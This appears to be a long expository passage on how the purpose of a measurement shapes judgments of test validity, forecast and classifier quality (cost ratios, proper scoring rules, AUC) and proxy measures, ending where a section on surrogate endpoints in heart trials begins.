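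Messick names two main threats to validity. A test may leave out part of the attribute, or its scores may vary for reasons unrelated to it. What counts as irrelevant can depend on the test's purpose. Suppose a science test has long, difficult written questions, so weak readers score low even when they know the science. That is a fault if teachers want to know who has learned the science. But if a college wants to predict who will pass a science course with a heavy reading list, Messick accepts that the effect of reading skill on the scores is relevant. A realist can again reply that the college has only chosen a different attribute to measure.

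Messick also included the social consequences of testing in validity, which made the theory controversial. Harm to pupils counts against validity if they do badly because the test leaves out skills they have, but Messick calls it a problem of social policy if the test describes them correctly and the harm comes from what a school does with the results. Messick still requires separate evidence for each use, showing that the scores are relevant to it and that the benefits of testing outweigh the drawbacks.

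The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional associations publish jointly (NCME, *Testing Standards*), follow Messick on the main point. The 2014 edition defines validity as the degree to which theory and evidence "support the interpretations of test scores for proposed uses of tests". On this definition, a claim that a test is valid is incomplete unless it names an interpretation and a use.

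### Kane's chain of inferences

Messick's definition admits almost any evidence, so it gives test developers little guidance on where to start or stop. Michael Kane's argument-based method, set out at length in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (Kane, 2013), is more practical. The developer first writes down the inferences that lead from test performance to the intended conclusion or action, then checks whether each inference is plausible.

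A ten-year-old scores 22 on the 60-point reading test, below the cutoff of 25. The district is considering whether to give pupils below the cutoff extra reading lessons or make them repeat the year. Either policy relies on four inferences.

- Scoring leads from the pupil's answers to the number 22. It requires a correct marking key, markers who apply it in the same way, and the same time limit in every school.
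- Generalisation leads from 22 on these questions, on this day, to the pupil's likely average over many similar tests. With a standard deviation of 4 points from one sitting to the next, that average could easily be as low as 18 or as high as 26.
- Extrapolation leads from performance on tests like this one to the construct, reading ability, which should also show when the pupil reads a textbook or a story. It fails if the test contains only short passages and the pupil gets lost in long ones.
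- The decision leads from the pupil's reading ability to an action. It requires a claim about what the action will do for pupils like this one.

The first three inferences are the same for both policies, so suppose they all hold and the district runs a trial with pupils who score around 22. On average, they gain 6 points over the next year if they move up with their class and have ordinary lessons, 10 points if they also get extra lessons, and 5 points if they repeat the year. The decision inference then holds for extra lessons and fails for repeating the year, and a more accurate reading test would not change this.

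*Evaluating Test Validity*, by Shepard, argues that a school cannot justify using a readiness test to hold young children back by showing that the scores correlate with later performance. The school needs evidence that low scorers gain from the extra year. The correlation shows only that the test can identify children who will struggle, and those children might struggle just as much a year later.

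Before using the test to decide who gets extra lessons, the district should also find out how much the lessons help better readers. If pupils who score 45 gain 6 points a year with or without the lessons, the district can use the test to direct the lessons to pupils who benefit from them. If every pupil would gain 4 extra points, the trial gives no reason to prefer low scorers, although the district might still want to put the weakest readers first.

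People also need more evidence when they want to conclude more from a test's scores. Hathcoat gives the example of 20 questions on statistical hypothesis testing. A lecturer who uses them to record what students learned on a course may only need to check that the questions match the course's objectives. A university that treats the same scores as a sign of aptitude for statistics, or uses them to place students in degree programmes, needs much stronger evidence.

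A weakness of Kane's method is that a developer may overlook an inference. In 1992 Kane illustrated the method with a test that places students in remedial algebra or calculus, and examined seven assumptions. Messick pointed out that none concerned the total score. Adding up the marks lets strength in some algebra skills make up for weakness in others, though a student may need all of them for calculus. Setting a minimum for each skill might place students better.

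### Validity as a fact about the test

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, return to something close to Kelley's question. They hold that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. On this view, if differences in reading ability cause differences in scores on the reading test, the test is valid for reading ability, regardless of how well the district uses the scores or whether it uses them at all.

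Borsboom argues for this view at length in the doctoral thesis *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*. The main argument is that Messick and Kane confuse what makes a test valid with how people find out that it is valid. One of Borsboom's examples is a "number test" that asks people to write down a number between 70 and 130. Borsboom interprets the answers as measuring no psychological attribute. The evidence strongly supports this interpretation, so on the evidence-based view the interpretation is valid, even though the test is plainly worthless as a measure.

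*The end of construct validity* gives the example of chemists who tried to measure phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly gave off. If validity is the strength of the evidence for an interpretation, their measures were valid at the time and became invalid when later chemists refuted the theory. On the causal account, they were never valid, because there was no phlogiston to measure. A follower of Messick could reply that the first conclusion isn't absurd, since a doctor's diagnosis can also be well supported and wrong. That is fair, but it means a "valid" interpretation may be false, and most people who ask whether a test is valid want to know whether it measures the attribute.

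Borsboom also argues that validity cannot be a correlation. Height and weight correlate at about 0.8 in the general population, but bathroom scales do not measure height. A metre stick works on rods that are all the same length, even though its readings do not correlate with length, because neither varies. A correlation also leaves out the direction of measurement, which runs from the attribute to the reading.

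This is also why Borsboom separates measurement from prediction. A psychologist who wants to measure extraversion should choose questions whose answers correlate with one another, since extraversion is supposed to cause all of them. A psychologist who wants to predict who will speak up in group discussions should choose questions that each add information the others lack, and the answers to these tend not to correlate. So a test that is better for one job will usually be worse for the other. Borsboom concludes that predictive usefulness should not count as validity, but the example is equally good evidence that which test is better depends on its purpose.

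On the causal account, validity doesn't come in degrees, because differences in the attribute either cause differences in the scores or they don't. Borsboom treats random error and bias as part of a separate question, how well the test measures the attribute. This makes validity easy to achieve. Tired pupils tend to get lower scores, so differences in tiredness cause differences in scores, and by this definition the reading test is a valid measure of tiredness. It is a bad measure because too much of the variation in scores comes from other causes, and how much of that a user can tolerate depends on the use. So on the causal account, whether a test is valid doesn't depend on its purpose, but whether it is good enough still does.

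The causal account also gives little guidance on tests that have no single attribute behind them. Researchers often calculate socio-economic status from income, education and neighbourhood. Borsboom holds that they construct it instead of measuring it, and that the choice of components depends on convention and usefulness. The same is true of the index of population health that Bradburn and colleagues discuss. In *Frankenstein's validity monster*, Borsboom and Wijsen (2016) concede that most educational tests are hard to tie to one attribute, because they often measure a mixture of knowledge from different fields. They don't think this is a reason to loosen the definition. But if reading ability is a mixture of decoding and background knowledge, the causal account may apply only to the parts of the score and not to the overall score.

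Even where the attribute is real, it is difficult to show that it causes the scores, and Hathcoat notes that Borsboom gives few details about how. The best example of how to do it is a task in which children say which way a balance will tip with weights at different distances from the centre. Psychologists have theories about the rules children use at different ages. A child who compares only the weights, for instance, will answer wrongly when the distances decide the answer. Each rule leads to a different pattern of mistakes, so the mistakes are evidence of which rule a child used. Few tests have such a detailed theory behind them.

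### Separating meaning from use

In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* (2016), Cizek agrees with Messick that validity belongs to interpretations of scores and comes in degrees, but agrees with Borsboom that it should not cover how people use the scores. Cizek therefore separates the question of what the scores mean from the question of whether anyone should use them for a particular purpose.

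Suppose a state requires students to pass a biology exam to get a high school diploma. Evidence that the exam matches the biology curriculum supports the claim that high scorers know the biology they were taught, but it doesn't show that students who fail should go without a diploma. If the requirement makes more students drop out, that is a reason to reconsider it, but it isn't evidence about whether the exam matches the curriculum. Cizek argues that evidence on one question can't make up for missing evidence on the other, and that this is why nobody has produced the single overall judgment that Messick's definition calls for.

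To find out what scores mean, Cizek would look at the test's content, how people arrive at their answers, how scores relate to other variables, and how the test was developed and given. To justify a use of the test, Cizek would consider its consequences and costs, whether it is fair, and whether something other than a test would work better. Cizek suggests borrowing methods for this from programme evaluation, which studies whether public programmes are worth having.

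A test's consequences can occasionally reveal what it measures. Cizek cites the psychologist Robert Guion's example of a test in which people packed golf balls into cartons from an assembly line very close to them. Women did better on average because the men's longer arms left them too cramped to move quickly. The men's higher failure rate was a consequence of the test, but it also showed that a test of packing speed was partly measuring arm length. Cizek considers such cases rare. Messick would take them as a reason to study consequences routinely, since nobody can know in advance which ones will expose a fault in the test.

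Cizek also claims that no use of a test is justified until evidence supports the meaning of its scores. Borsboom sees no reason why a test intended for prediction must first measure any attribute. For example, the designers of the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a long questionnaire, built it to predict psychiatric diagnoses. Cizek could answer that "people with this score often receive this diagnosis" is an interpretation and needs evidence. That seems right, but the intended use supplies this interpretation, so what the scores mean and whether their use is justified are less separate questions than Cizek suggests.

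### A good test put to a bad use

Suppose the district makes every pupil who scores below 25 repeat the year. The test measures reading ability accurately, but those pupils learn less than they would have if they had moved up.

Kane would say that the decision inference fails, so this use of the scores is not valid, although interpreting them as a measure of reading ability may be. The *Standards* support the same conclusion. Messick would say that the district has not validated this use, because it has no evidence that testing is useful for this purpose. But he would treat the harm to the pupils as a problem of social policy, because it comes from an accurate description of them. For Borsboom and Wijsen, the test is valid and the district has a bad policy. They regard the claim that a thermometer is valid for measuring temperature as a different kind of claim from the claim that it is right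 to hire people by IQ. Cizek would say that the scores mean what the district thinks they mean and that its use of them is unjustified.

So far the dispute is mostly verbal. All sides could accept the same facts, and none would try to fix the problem by rewriting the test. Borsboom does not deny that a test's usefulness depends on its purpose. In other cases, the disagreement is substantive.

Borsboom and Wijsen object that a single overall judgment of validity suggests that good consequences can offset poor measurement, or the reverse. Borsboom illustrates the problem with a medical programme that selects applicants from two ethnic groups by IQ. The selectors want an unbiased test, the best doctors and the same cutoff for everybody, but they generally can't have all three. To see why, suppose that ability averages 100 in both groups and follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of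 15 in group A and 10 in group B. The test adds random error with a standard deviation of 5 in both groups. Ability then accounts for 90% of the variance in scores in group A (225/250) and 80% in group B (100/125).

The best estimate of an applicant's ability is therefore 100 plus 90% of the difference between the score and 100 in group A, and 100 plus 80% of that difference in group B. An A applicant who scores 119 has an estimated ability of 117.1, and a B applicant who scores 120 has an estimated ability of 116. A common cutoff of 120 would admit the B applicant and reject the A applicant, who is probably more able. To choose the most able applicants, selectors who set a cutoff of 120 for group A would need a cutoff of 122.5 for group B, which many people would find unfair. The selectors could instead use a test on which equal scores predict equal performance in both groups, but that test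 would not be an unbiased measure of ability.

Borsboom concludes that these qualities don't add up to a single amount of validity. Messick could answer that selectors still have to weigh them against one another to reach a decision. But the weight each quality deserves depends on the selectors' goals, so the overall judgment does too, even though the facts about ability and error don't.

The two sides also disagree about whether the thing a test measures has to exist. Hathcoat quotes Messick as allowing that some useful constructs have no counterpart in reality. Borsboom doesn't see how a test could be valid for measuring something that isn't there. This disagreement affects what evidence researchers look for. Someone who follows Messick may support a test of critical thinking by showing that its scores correlate with other measures as theory predicts. Someone who follows Borsboom and colleagues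 will want to know how differences in critical thinking produce different answers, and will not accept correlations as a substitute, however many there are.

The choice of words also affects who has to provide evidence. If a publisher can call a test valid because it measures reading ability, a district may assume the test is safe to use for holding pupils back. If validity covers uses, someone has to show that holding them back works. Borsboom and Wijsen fear the opposite mistake, that people will excuse a poor measure because they mean well. Cizek's division guards against both mistakes, but only if somebody justifies each use, and Cizek admits that methods for doing so are much less developed than methods for finding out what scores mean.

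## Can the best forecast or classifier be named without knowing the decision?

Much of the dispute over validity comes from doubt about what a test score means. A yes-or-no forecast leaves less room for doubt, because anyone can check later whether the event happened. But people may still disagree about which of two forecasting systems is better, because a system can either miss an event or raise a false alarm. Simple arithmetic shows how much the ranking depends on what the forecasts are for.

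### Three frost warnings

Suppose two systems warn fruit growers of frost, and frost occurs on 20 of the next 100 nights. System A misses 11 of the frosts and raises 1 false alarm. System B misses 1 frost and raises 31 false alarms. A's accuracy, the share of nights it gets right, is 88%, and B's is 68%.

A grower who trusts the warnings loses fruit after a miss and wastes fuel after a false alarm. Let a false alarm cost c and a miss cost 1 − c, where the cost ratio c is a number between 0 and 1. The total loss is then

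loss = c × false alarms + (1 − c) × misses.

This comes to 11 − 10c for A and 1 + 30c for B. The two are equal at c = 0.25, where a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm. B is better below that point and A above it. For a grower with c = 0.05, a lost crop is 19 times as bad as a wasted night of heating, and A's loss of 10.5 is more than four times B's 2.5.

Now add a system C, which misses 1 frost and raises 1 false alarm.

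| System | Misses | False alarms | Accuracy | Loss at c = 0.05 | Loss at c = 0.25 | Loss at c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 1 | 88% | 10.5 | 8.5 | 6 |
| B | 1 | 31 | 68% | 2.5 | 8.5 | 16 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 98% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The better forecast also depends on how common frost is. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2018), in *Threshold Choice Methods*, use the term "operating condition" for the costs of the errors and the share of cases in which the event occurs. A misses 55% of frosts and raises a false alarm on 1.25% of frost-free nights, while B's rates are 5% and 38.75%. If the rates stayed the same in a valley with 2 frosts in 100 nights, A would average 1.1 misses and 1.2 false alarms, and B 0.1 misses and 38 false alarms. B would then be better only below c = 0.026, so the grower with c = 0.05 should switch to A.

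### When one system is better for everyone

C's loss is 1 at every cost ratio, which is never higher than A's or B's. An adviser can recommend C without asking growers what they grow, as long as C costs no more and its warnings come no later. Two systems can be ranked without knowing the purpose exactly when one dominates the other in this way. If each does better at some cost ratio, someone has to specify which cost ratios matter before the two can be ranked.

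The statistician David Blackwell extended this idea from yes-or-no choices to decisions of every kind. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) treats an experiment as anything that produces an observation whose probabilities depend on the true state of the world, so a frost warning counts as one. One experiment is more informative than another if, in every decision problem, its user can achieve any expected losses that the other's user can.

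Nobody could check this for every possible decision, but Blackwell's theorem gives a single test. The first experiment is more informative exactly when someone who sees only its result could imitate the second by adding random noise. One direction is easy, because anyone who can imitate the second experiment can copy whatever its users do. The other direction is harder, and in 1951 Blackwell proved it only for cases with two possible states, such as frost and no frost. Others had proved the general result only for experiments with a finite number of outcomes, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a new proof that removed this restriction.

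C passes the test against both A and B. Someone with access to C could match A's error rates exactly by repeating each of C's warnings with probability 71/150 and issuing a warning with probability 1/150 when C gave none. To imitate B, they would repeat 98% of C's warnings and add warnings on 38% of the nights when C gave none.

No such recipe turns A into B or B into A. Frost follows 90% of A's warnings and 38% of B's. When there is no warning, frost follows 12% of the time with A and 2% with B. Random noise can only pull these figures towards the overall frost rate of 20%, so it cannot make A's all-clears as reliable as B's or B's warnings as reliable as A's.

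Blackwell also lets users respond to a warning as they like. A grower with c = 0.05 who had only A would do better to ignore it and heat every night. That would waste fuel on 80 nights and cost 4, compared with 10.5 for following A. Following B would still be better, at 2.5.

Blackwell's order does not rank pairs like A and B. *Blackwell without Priors* (2025) proposes another order, intended for robust decision-making, that keeps all of Blackwell's rankings and also ranks some of the pairs his order cannot compare.

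### Scoring a probability

A, B and C give only yes-or-no forecasts, whereas a forecaster who gives a probability leaves the decision to the user. If the chance of frost is p, the average cost is c(1 − p) with heating and (1 − c)p without it. The two are equal when p = c, so a grower should heat when the forecast probability is above c. A 20% chance of frost is enough reason to heat for the grower with c = 0.05, but not for one with c = 0.4.

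A scoring rule grades a probability forecast against what happened. Here the grade is a penalty, so lower is better. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters expect to do best by stating the probability they actually believe. Some natural formulas fail this test. *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein 2017) gives the example of an urn with a red, a green and a blue ball, from which somebody draws one at random. Suppose the penalty is the total distance between the stated probabilities and the truth, which is 1 for the colour drawn and 0 for the others. Someone who gives each colour a probability of 1/3 gets a penalty of 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 4/3. Someone who absurdly gives every colour a probability of 0 gets only 1, whichever ball is drawn.

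Schervish proved in *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989) that, apart from some technical exceptions, the proper scoring rules for yes-or-no events are the weighted averages of users' losses over cost ratios. Let w(c) be the weight on growers with cost ratio c, and suppose the forecaster says x. If frost comes, the growers with c above x have not heated, and each loses 1 − c. If it doesn't, those with c below x have heated for nothing, and each loses c. Adding up the losses gives

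penalty if the event happens: S₁(x) = ∫ₓ¹ (1 − c) w(c) dc

penalty if it does not: S₀(x) = ∫₀ˣ c w(c) dc.

Any score of this form is proper. If the forecaster reports the probability they believe, every grower makes the decision the forecaster thinks best for that grower, so no other report could lower the expected loss at any c, or the average over all values of c.

The more surprising part is that every regular proper score has this form. *Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024) gives a short proof for smooth scores. A forecaster who believes p but says x expects a penalty of p S₁(x) + (1 − p) S₀(x). If the score is proper, this is lowest at x = p, so its slope there must be zero:

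p S₁′(p) + (1 − p) S₀′(p) = 0.

It follows that S₀′(p)/p and −S₁′(p)/(1 − p) are equal, and we write w(p) for their shared value. It is never negative, because penalties do not fall as a forecast moves away from the truth. Integrating S₀′(p) = p w(p) and S₁′(p) = −(1 − p) w(p), with no penalty for a perfect forecast, gives the two formulas above.

The two best-known proper scores come from different weights. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome equal to 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. It comes from a weight of 2 at every cost ratio, since 2∫ₓ¹ (1 − c) dc = (1 − x)² and 2∫₀ˣ c dc = x². The log score is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It comes from the weight 1/(c(1 − c)), since ∫ₓ¹ dc/c = −ln x and ∫₀ˣ dc/(1 − c) = −ln(1 − x).

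Published versions of the Brier result differ in their constants. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) equates the Brier score with the plain average of the losses, which leaves out a factor of 2. If a forecaster says 0.7 and the event happens, the Brier score is 0.3² = 0.09, but the plain average is 0.045. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues get the right answer by letting the two costs add up to 2 instead of 1. The missing factor doesn't change any ranking by Brier score, but it would mislead anyone converting a score into money.

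The Brier score weights every cost ratio equally. The log score gives a weight of 4 to c = 0.5 and about 101 to c = 0.01, so it suits people for whom one kind of error is far worse than the other. The two scores can rank real forecasts differently. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) compares day-ahead forecasts of solar flares for 2016 and 2017. The Korean Space Weather Agency had a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin, 0.184 against 0.193. But the Korean agency's log score was infinite, against 0.587 for Dublin, because at least once it gave zero probability to something that then happened. The economist Reinhard Selten objected that the log score makes such a mistake "an unforgivable sin", which he considered an unacceptable value judgment.

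Some comparisons in the same study don't depend on the choice of score. Dimitriadis and colleagues plot each forecast's average loss against the cost ratio, producing what they call a Murphy curve. The curve for the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) was below the Korean agency's at every cost ratio, so on this record NOAA's forecast was better for every user and on every proper score. NOAA's curve was also below the Belgian observatory's at nearly every cost ratio, but not all. Pruss (2025) traces the connection back to Blackwell. For a given question, an experiment that ranks at least as high as another in Blackwell's sense is at least as good on every proper score.

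### Accuracy and AUC

People who rank systems by accuracy treat a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, which means setting c at 1/2. The loss is then half the number of errors, so accuracy is 1 minus twice the loss per case. This gives an accuracy of 1 − 2 × 6/100 = 0.88 for A and 1 − 2 × 16/100 = 0.68 for B.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues show that accuracy can also suit a varied group of users. If a system's yes-or-no answers are fixed and its users' cost ratios are spread evenly from 0 to 1, averaging the loss over those users gives the same accuracy figure. For example, 11 − 10c averages 6 over that range, which is also its value at c = 1/2. Because the loss is a straight line in c, the same is true of any group whose cost ratios average 1/2. Fruit growers who nearly all fear frost more than fuel bills are not such a group. Courts are not either, because, as Flores and colleagues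 point out, judging sentencing decisions by accuracy treats wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release as equally bad. Designers of AI tests face a similar choice when they set the penalty for a wrong answer.

Accuracy also ignores differences between probabilities on the same side of the cutoff. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) considers two sources that give the same event probabilities of 0.3 and 0.8. Averaging these gives 0.55, while multiplying the odds gives 0.63. Both methods predict the event at a cutoff of 1/2, so they get the same accuracy score here, but someone who acts only above 0.6 would act on the second forecast and not the first.

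The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, seems to avoid the problem because it needs no cutoff. It is the chance that a system gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case in which the event happened than to one in which it did not. The statistician David Hand objected that AUC has cost ratios built into it too, and that the system being judged supplies them. Flores and colleagues give the formula for a calibrated system, meaning one whose forecasts of 20% come true 20% of the time, and so on. If π is the share of cases in which the event occurs,

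AUC = 1 − (average loss) / (2π(1 − π)),

where the average runs over cost ratios distributed like the system's own forecasts. Suppose one cancer model gives most patients a risk near 2% and another gives most of them a risk near 10%. AUC then judges the first mainly on decisions in which a false alarm is 1/49 as bad as a miss, and the second mainly on decisions in which it is 1/9 as bad. But how bad it is to miss a cancer doesn't depend on which model a hospital buys.

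Hernández-Orallo and colleagues defend AUC by looking at how users turn scores into decisions. A hospital with limited intensive-care beds can't admit every patient above a given risk, so it ranks patients by risk and admits those at the top. If the share of cases selected varies evenly with the cost ratio, the expected loss depends only on AUC and the share of events, and the same mix of cost ratios applies to every model.

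Their example compares a naive Bayes model with a decision tree. The naive Bayes model has the better AUC, 0.79 against 0.67, but the worse Brier score, 0.33 against 0.24. If users act whenever the score is above c, its loss averaged over the same even spread of cost ratios is 0.328, against 0.231 for the tree. If they instead select a share of cases that matches c, its average loss is 0.188, against 0.248 for the tree. So even knowing all the costs isn't enough to tell which model is better, because the answer also depends on how people will use the scores. This answers Hand by identifying a purpose for AUC, so whether AUC is the right measure still depends on the purpose.

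Flores and colleagues used a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to review which metrics researchers used in 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences: ICML (machine learning), FAccT (fairness and accountability) and CHIL (health). More than half of the papers on binary classifiers at ICML and FAccT reported accuracy, and AUC was the second most common metric. At CHIL, AUC was the most common. Fewer than 15% of the papers used proper scores such as Brier or log, and fewer than 5% did at ICML.

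Flores and colleagues see a mismatch between the metrics researchers report and most real uses, which they think involve separate decisions about each case and uncertainty about how bad each type of error is. The survey only partly supports this. It counts the metrics researchers reported, but researchers comparing algorithms may have no particular use in mind, and in some tasks the two types of error are about equally bad.

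The case study by Flores and colleagues is stronger evidence that the choice of metric matters. Doctors may offer the drug tamoxifen to women whose risk of breast cancer is high enough, but guidelines set the threshold anywhere from 1.66% to 3%. These thresholds imply that needless treatment is between about 1/59 and 1/32 as bad as a missed cancer. Flores and colleagues compared four models, one of which they had trained with a 2% threshold in mind. That model had the worst Brier score over the full range of cost ratios, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the others. But when they averaged only over the disputed range, its loss was about 18% lower than the others'. This ranking is useful to doctors who disagree on the exact threshold, as long as they agree on which thresholds are plausible.

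### Two weather models

Raeth and Ludwig (2025), in *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, similarly compared IFS ENS, the physics-based system of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, with Arches, a machine-learning weather model. Each produced sets of 50 forecasts for 2021, up to 15 days ahead. The usual way to compare such forecasts is the continuous ranked probability score, which for temperature adds up the Brier scores for "will it be no warmer than z?" over every value of z.

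Raeth and Ludwig instead gave the forecasts to simulated users, who took whichever action had the lowest expected cost according to the forecast. They recorded what each action cost given the weather that followed. They also measured the cost gap, the difference between the cost users expected from the forecast and the cost they paid.

In the frost task, growers decided whether to protect their plants. Raeth and Ludwig varied the temperature at which the plants die, from −4 °C to 4 °C, and the relative cost of the two errors. At 15 days ahead, Arches and IFS did about equally well on the usual score. But growers who relied on Arches paid up to 15% less than those who relied on IFS when their plants were hardy, and up to 11% more when their plants were sensitive. The cost gap was up to 19% smaller with Arches for hardy plants and up to 15% larger for sensitive ones.

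In the heat task, officials decided whether to protect vulnerable people on days that might reach between 30 °C and 38 °C. The usual score again showed little difference, but at 10 days ahead and for the highest temperatures, Arches had a cost gap up to 18% smaller and costs up to 9% lower. It did better around the Mediterranean than in central Europe.

Wind farms had to promise an amount of power in advance and pay a penalty if they fell short. The differences were small. At one day ahead, which matters most for trading, IFS had the slightly better usual score, but Arches had the smaller cost gap under the heaviest penalty. Raeth and Ludwig suspect that results on the wind task differ less from the usual score because the task's decisions depend on the whole range of wind speeds and it penalizes errors similarly across that range.

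Raeth and Ludwig looked for existing cost functions for weather decisions and found none, so they made up plausible ones for all three tasks. The largest percentages come from the most extreme settings they tried, and the simulated users trusted the forecasts completely. The two models were also checked against different weather records, which may explain some of the difference between them. The study shows that a small change in the task can reverse a ranking, but not how often this happens to real growers.

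People who want a score for their own purpose can also be misled if they grade only the cases they care about. Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, imagines an agency that compares how well two systems predict heavy rain by scoring only the hours with at least 20 mm. A forecaster who knows this will always predict heavy rain, since ordinary hours never count. Taggart instead proposes scoring every hour but putting the weight on the decision thresholds that matter. In a test on synthetic data, two systems had almost the same squared error overall, but one was clearly better below a value of 10 and the other above it.

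### One forecast for many users

A weather service may not know its users' cost ratios. *Aligning the Evaluation of Probabilistic Predictions with Downstream Value* (Shahroudi, Komisarenko and Kull, 2025) notes that developers of weather models can't foresee every use. They still have to choose between versions of a model, and they can use a general score such as Brier to do so. Dimitriadis and colleagues prefer the Brier score to accuracy as a general measure because it covers every cost ratio instead of one.

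This reply has some force. Shahroudi and colleagues note that an optimal forecast ranks first for every use, and that only the ranking of flawed forecasts depends on the use. Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei (2024), in *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts*, show this with simulated events whose chances range from 0 to 50%. One forecaster states the true chance every time, a second halves it, a third doubles it and a fourth adds random noise. The first has the best average Brier score, 0.100, and no user would do better with any of the others. The halved forecasts come second at 0.106, ahead of the noisy ones at 0.108. Yet users who act when the forecast chance reaches about 20% would do better with the noisy forecasts than with the halved ones. Real forecasts all have flaws, so developers usually face comparisons like the one between the halved and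 noisy forecasts.

There is more than one way to average evenly over all cost ratios, so an even average is not neutral. Flores and colleagues show that the log score also gives equal weight to all users, provided they are spread evenly over the log-odds, ln(c/(1 − c)), instead of over the cost ratio c itself. For cost ratios between 0.01 and 0.99, spreading users evenly over c puts about 4% of them below 0.05, while spreading them evenly over the log-odds puts about 18% there. Treating users equally gives no reason to prefer either scale. The Brier score therefore assumes a mix of purposes, just as the log score does, even when the person using it has no particular purpose in mind.

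Some philosophers would reject this description because they hold that accuracy is valuable in itself, and that a proper score measures how close a belief is to the truth, not what it is worth to a fruit grower. Schervish's theorem doesn't refute them, because a score that can be rewritten as an average of losses isn't necessarily about losses. But they still have to choose among infinitely many proper scores. All of these scores improve when a forecast moves towards the truth, but they differ in how they trade one error against another. Many of these philosophers favour the Brier score. Levinstein doubts that any intuitive idea of accuracy could make one score correct for everybody.

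Levinstein thinks a score measures what a belief is worth before one knows which decisions will depend on it. The weight on each cost ratio should then be the probability of facing such a decision times what is at stake in it. Whether the chance of one's house burning down this year is 1% or 0.01% affects how much insurance to buy, but whether it is one in a million or one in ten million affects nothing. So the weight should be high for small cost ratios, as in the log score, but unlike in the log score, it should fade away for the smallest ones.

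A weather service may know enough about its users to choose weights in this way. Forecasters at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology adjust an automated thunderstorm forecast by hand. Loveday and colleagues found that, in next-day forecasts over tropical waters, the adjusted version was at least as good for most users but worse for those who act at probabilities between 22% and 29%. The forecasters had often kept the probability just below 30%, which helped users who act at 30% or more and harmed those who act at slightly lower probabilities. Whether the adjustments were an improvement overall depends on how many users are in each group and how much they stand to lose.

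The Bureau could also publish the whole Murphy curve, so that users could look up the loss at their own cost ratio. People with different aims could then use the same result, as they could with the mass of the W boson because its uncertainty was stated. The curve wouldn't help the organisers of a forecasting contest, who need a single winner and so have to choose the weights themselves.

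## When is a proxy measure good enough, and for what?

Many outcomes that people care about, such as a patient's survival or a child's education, take years to observe or have no agreed measure, so people use a proxy. Whether the proxy is good enough depends on its use, especially on whether people want to predict the outcome or change it.

### Two steps from a score to a goal

A proxy can fail because the score misrepresents the measurand (the quantity being measured) or because the measurand is a poor guide to what people care about. When a school counts the words a child reads aloud in a minute, the measurand is reading speed, but the school cares about comprehension. The count understates the reading speed of a child with a sore throat. Reading speed is itself a poor guide to comprehension for a child who pronounces every word quickly but couldn't say what the story was about.

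Suppose the count correlates with reading speed at 0.9, and reading speed correlates with comprehension at 0.6. If the errors at the two steps are unrelated, the count correlates with comprehension at 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. If all three measures also follow a bell curve, then of two children picked at random, the one with the higher count understands more about 68% of the time (1/2 + arcsin(0.54)/π). That may be enough for sorting a class into rough groups.

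The count is much less informative about the size of a difference in comprehension. When one child's count is two standard deviations above another's, that child is on average only about 1.1 standard deviations ahead in comprehension, and in nearly one in five such pairs the child with the lower count understands more. Ratios of counts don't translate into ratios of comprehension either, since a child who reads twice as fast as another doesn't necessarily understand twice as much.

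Even the rough order can be wrong if the errors at the two steps are related. Children who rush through a test may get a higher count than they would at their usual speed and also take in less of the story. If the count has a correlation of 0.6 with usual speed, and usual speed has a correlation of 0.6 with comprehension, the correlation between the count and comprehension could be anywhere from −0.28 to 1. It is guaranteed to be positive only if the squares of the two positive correlations add up to more than 1. The school therefore needs to compare the counts directly with comprehension for at least some children, and not just check each step separately.

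### What a proxy leaves out

How the second step can go wrong depends on how the proxy relates to the goal. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* distinguishes proxies that omit some of the features people care about, proxies that include them all but combine them too simply, and proxies that measure something else merely correlated with the goal.

Suppose a school wants its reading programmes to improve both comprehension and enjoyment, and comprehension matters three times as much.

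| Programme | Comprehension | Enjoyment | True value (3 × comprehension + enjoyment) | Unweighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily drill | 7 | 1 | 22 | 8 |
| Reading club | 5 | 6 | 21 | 11 |
| Ordinary lessons | 6 | 2 | 20 | 8 |

If the school measures only comprehension, it will wrongly prefer ordinary lessons to the reading club. Comprehension alone would be good enough for comparing programmes that children enjoy equally. If the school adds the two scores because it doesn't know their weights, it will wrongly prefer the reading club to daily drill. The unweighted sum would still pick the right programme whenever one was better on both features, because the weights wouldn't matter.

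The school could also count library loans, on the grounds that good readers borrow more books. This correlated proxy includes neither feature, so it works only as long as whatever connects loans with reading stays the same. If the library moves next to the playground, loans may rise without anyone reading better.

Neth grants that a flawed proxy can be locally valid, meaning that small changes from the present situation that raise the proxy also improve things, though larger changes might not.

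### Heartbeats and deaths

Medical researchers call a proxy outcome in a trial a surrogate endpoint. The best-known case of one failing is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial. Heart attack survivors are more likely to die suddenly if they have premature beats in the ventricles, the heart's lower chambers. Some drugs suppress these beats, but according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), nobody knew whether suppressing them also reduced the risk of death.

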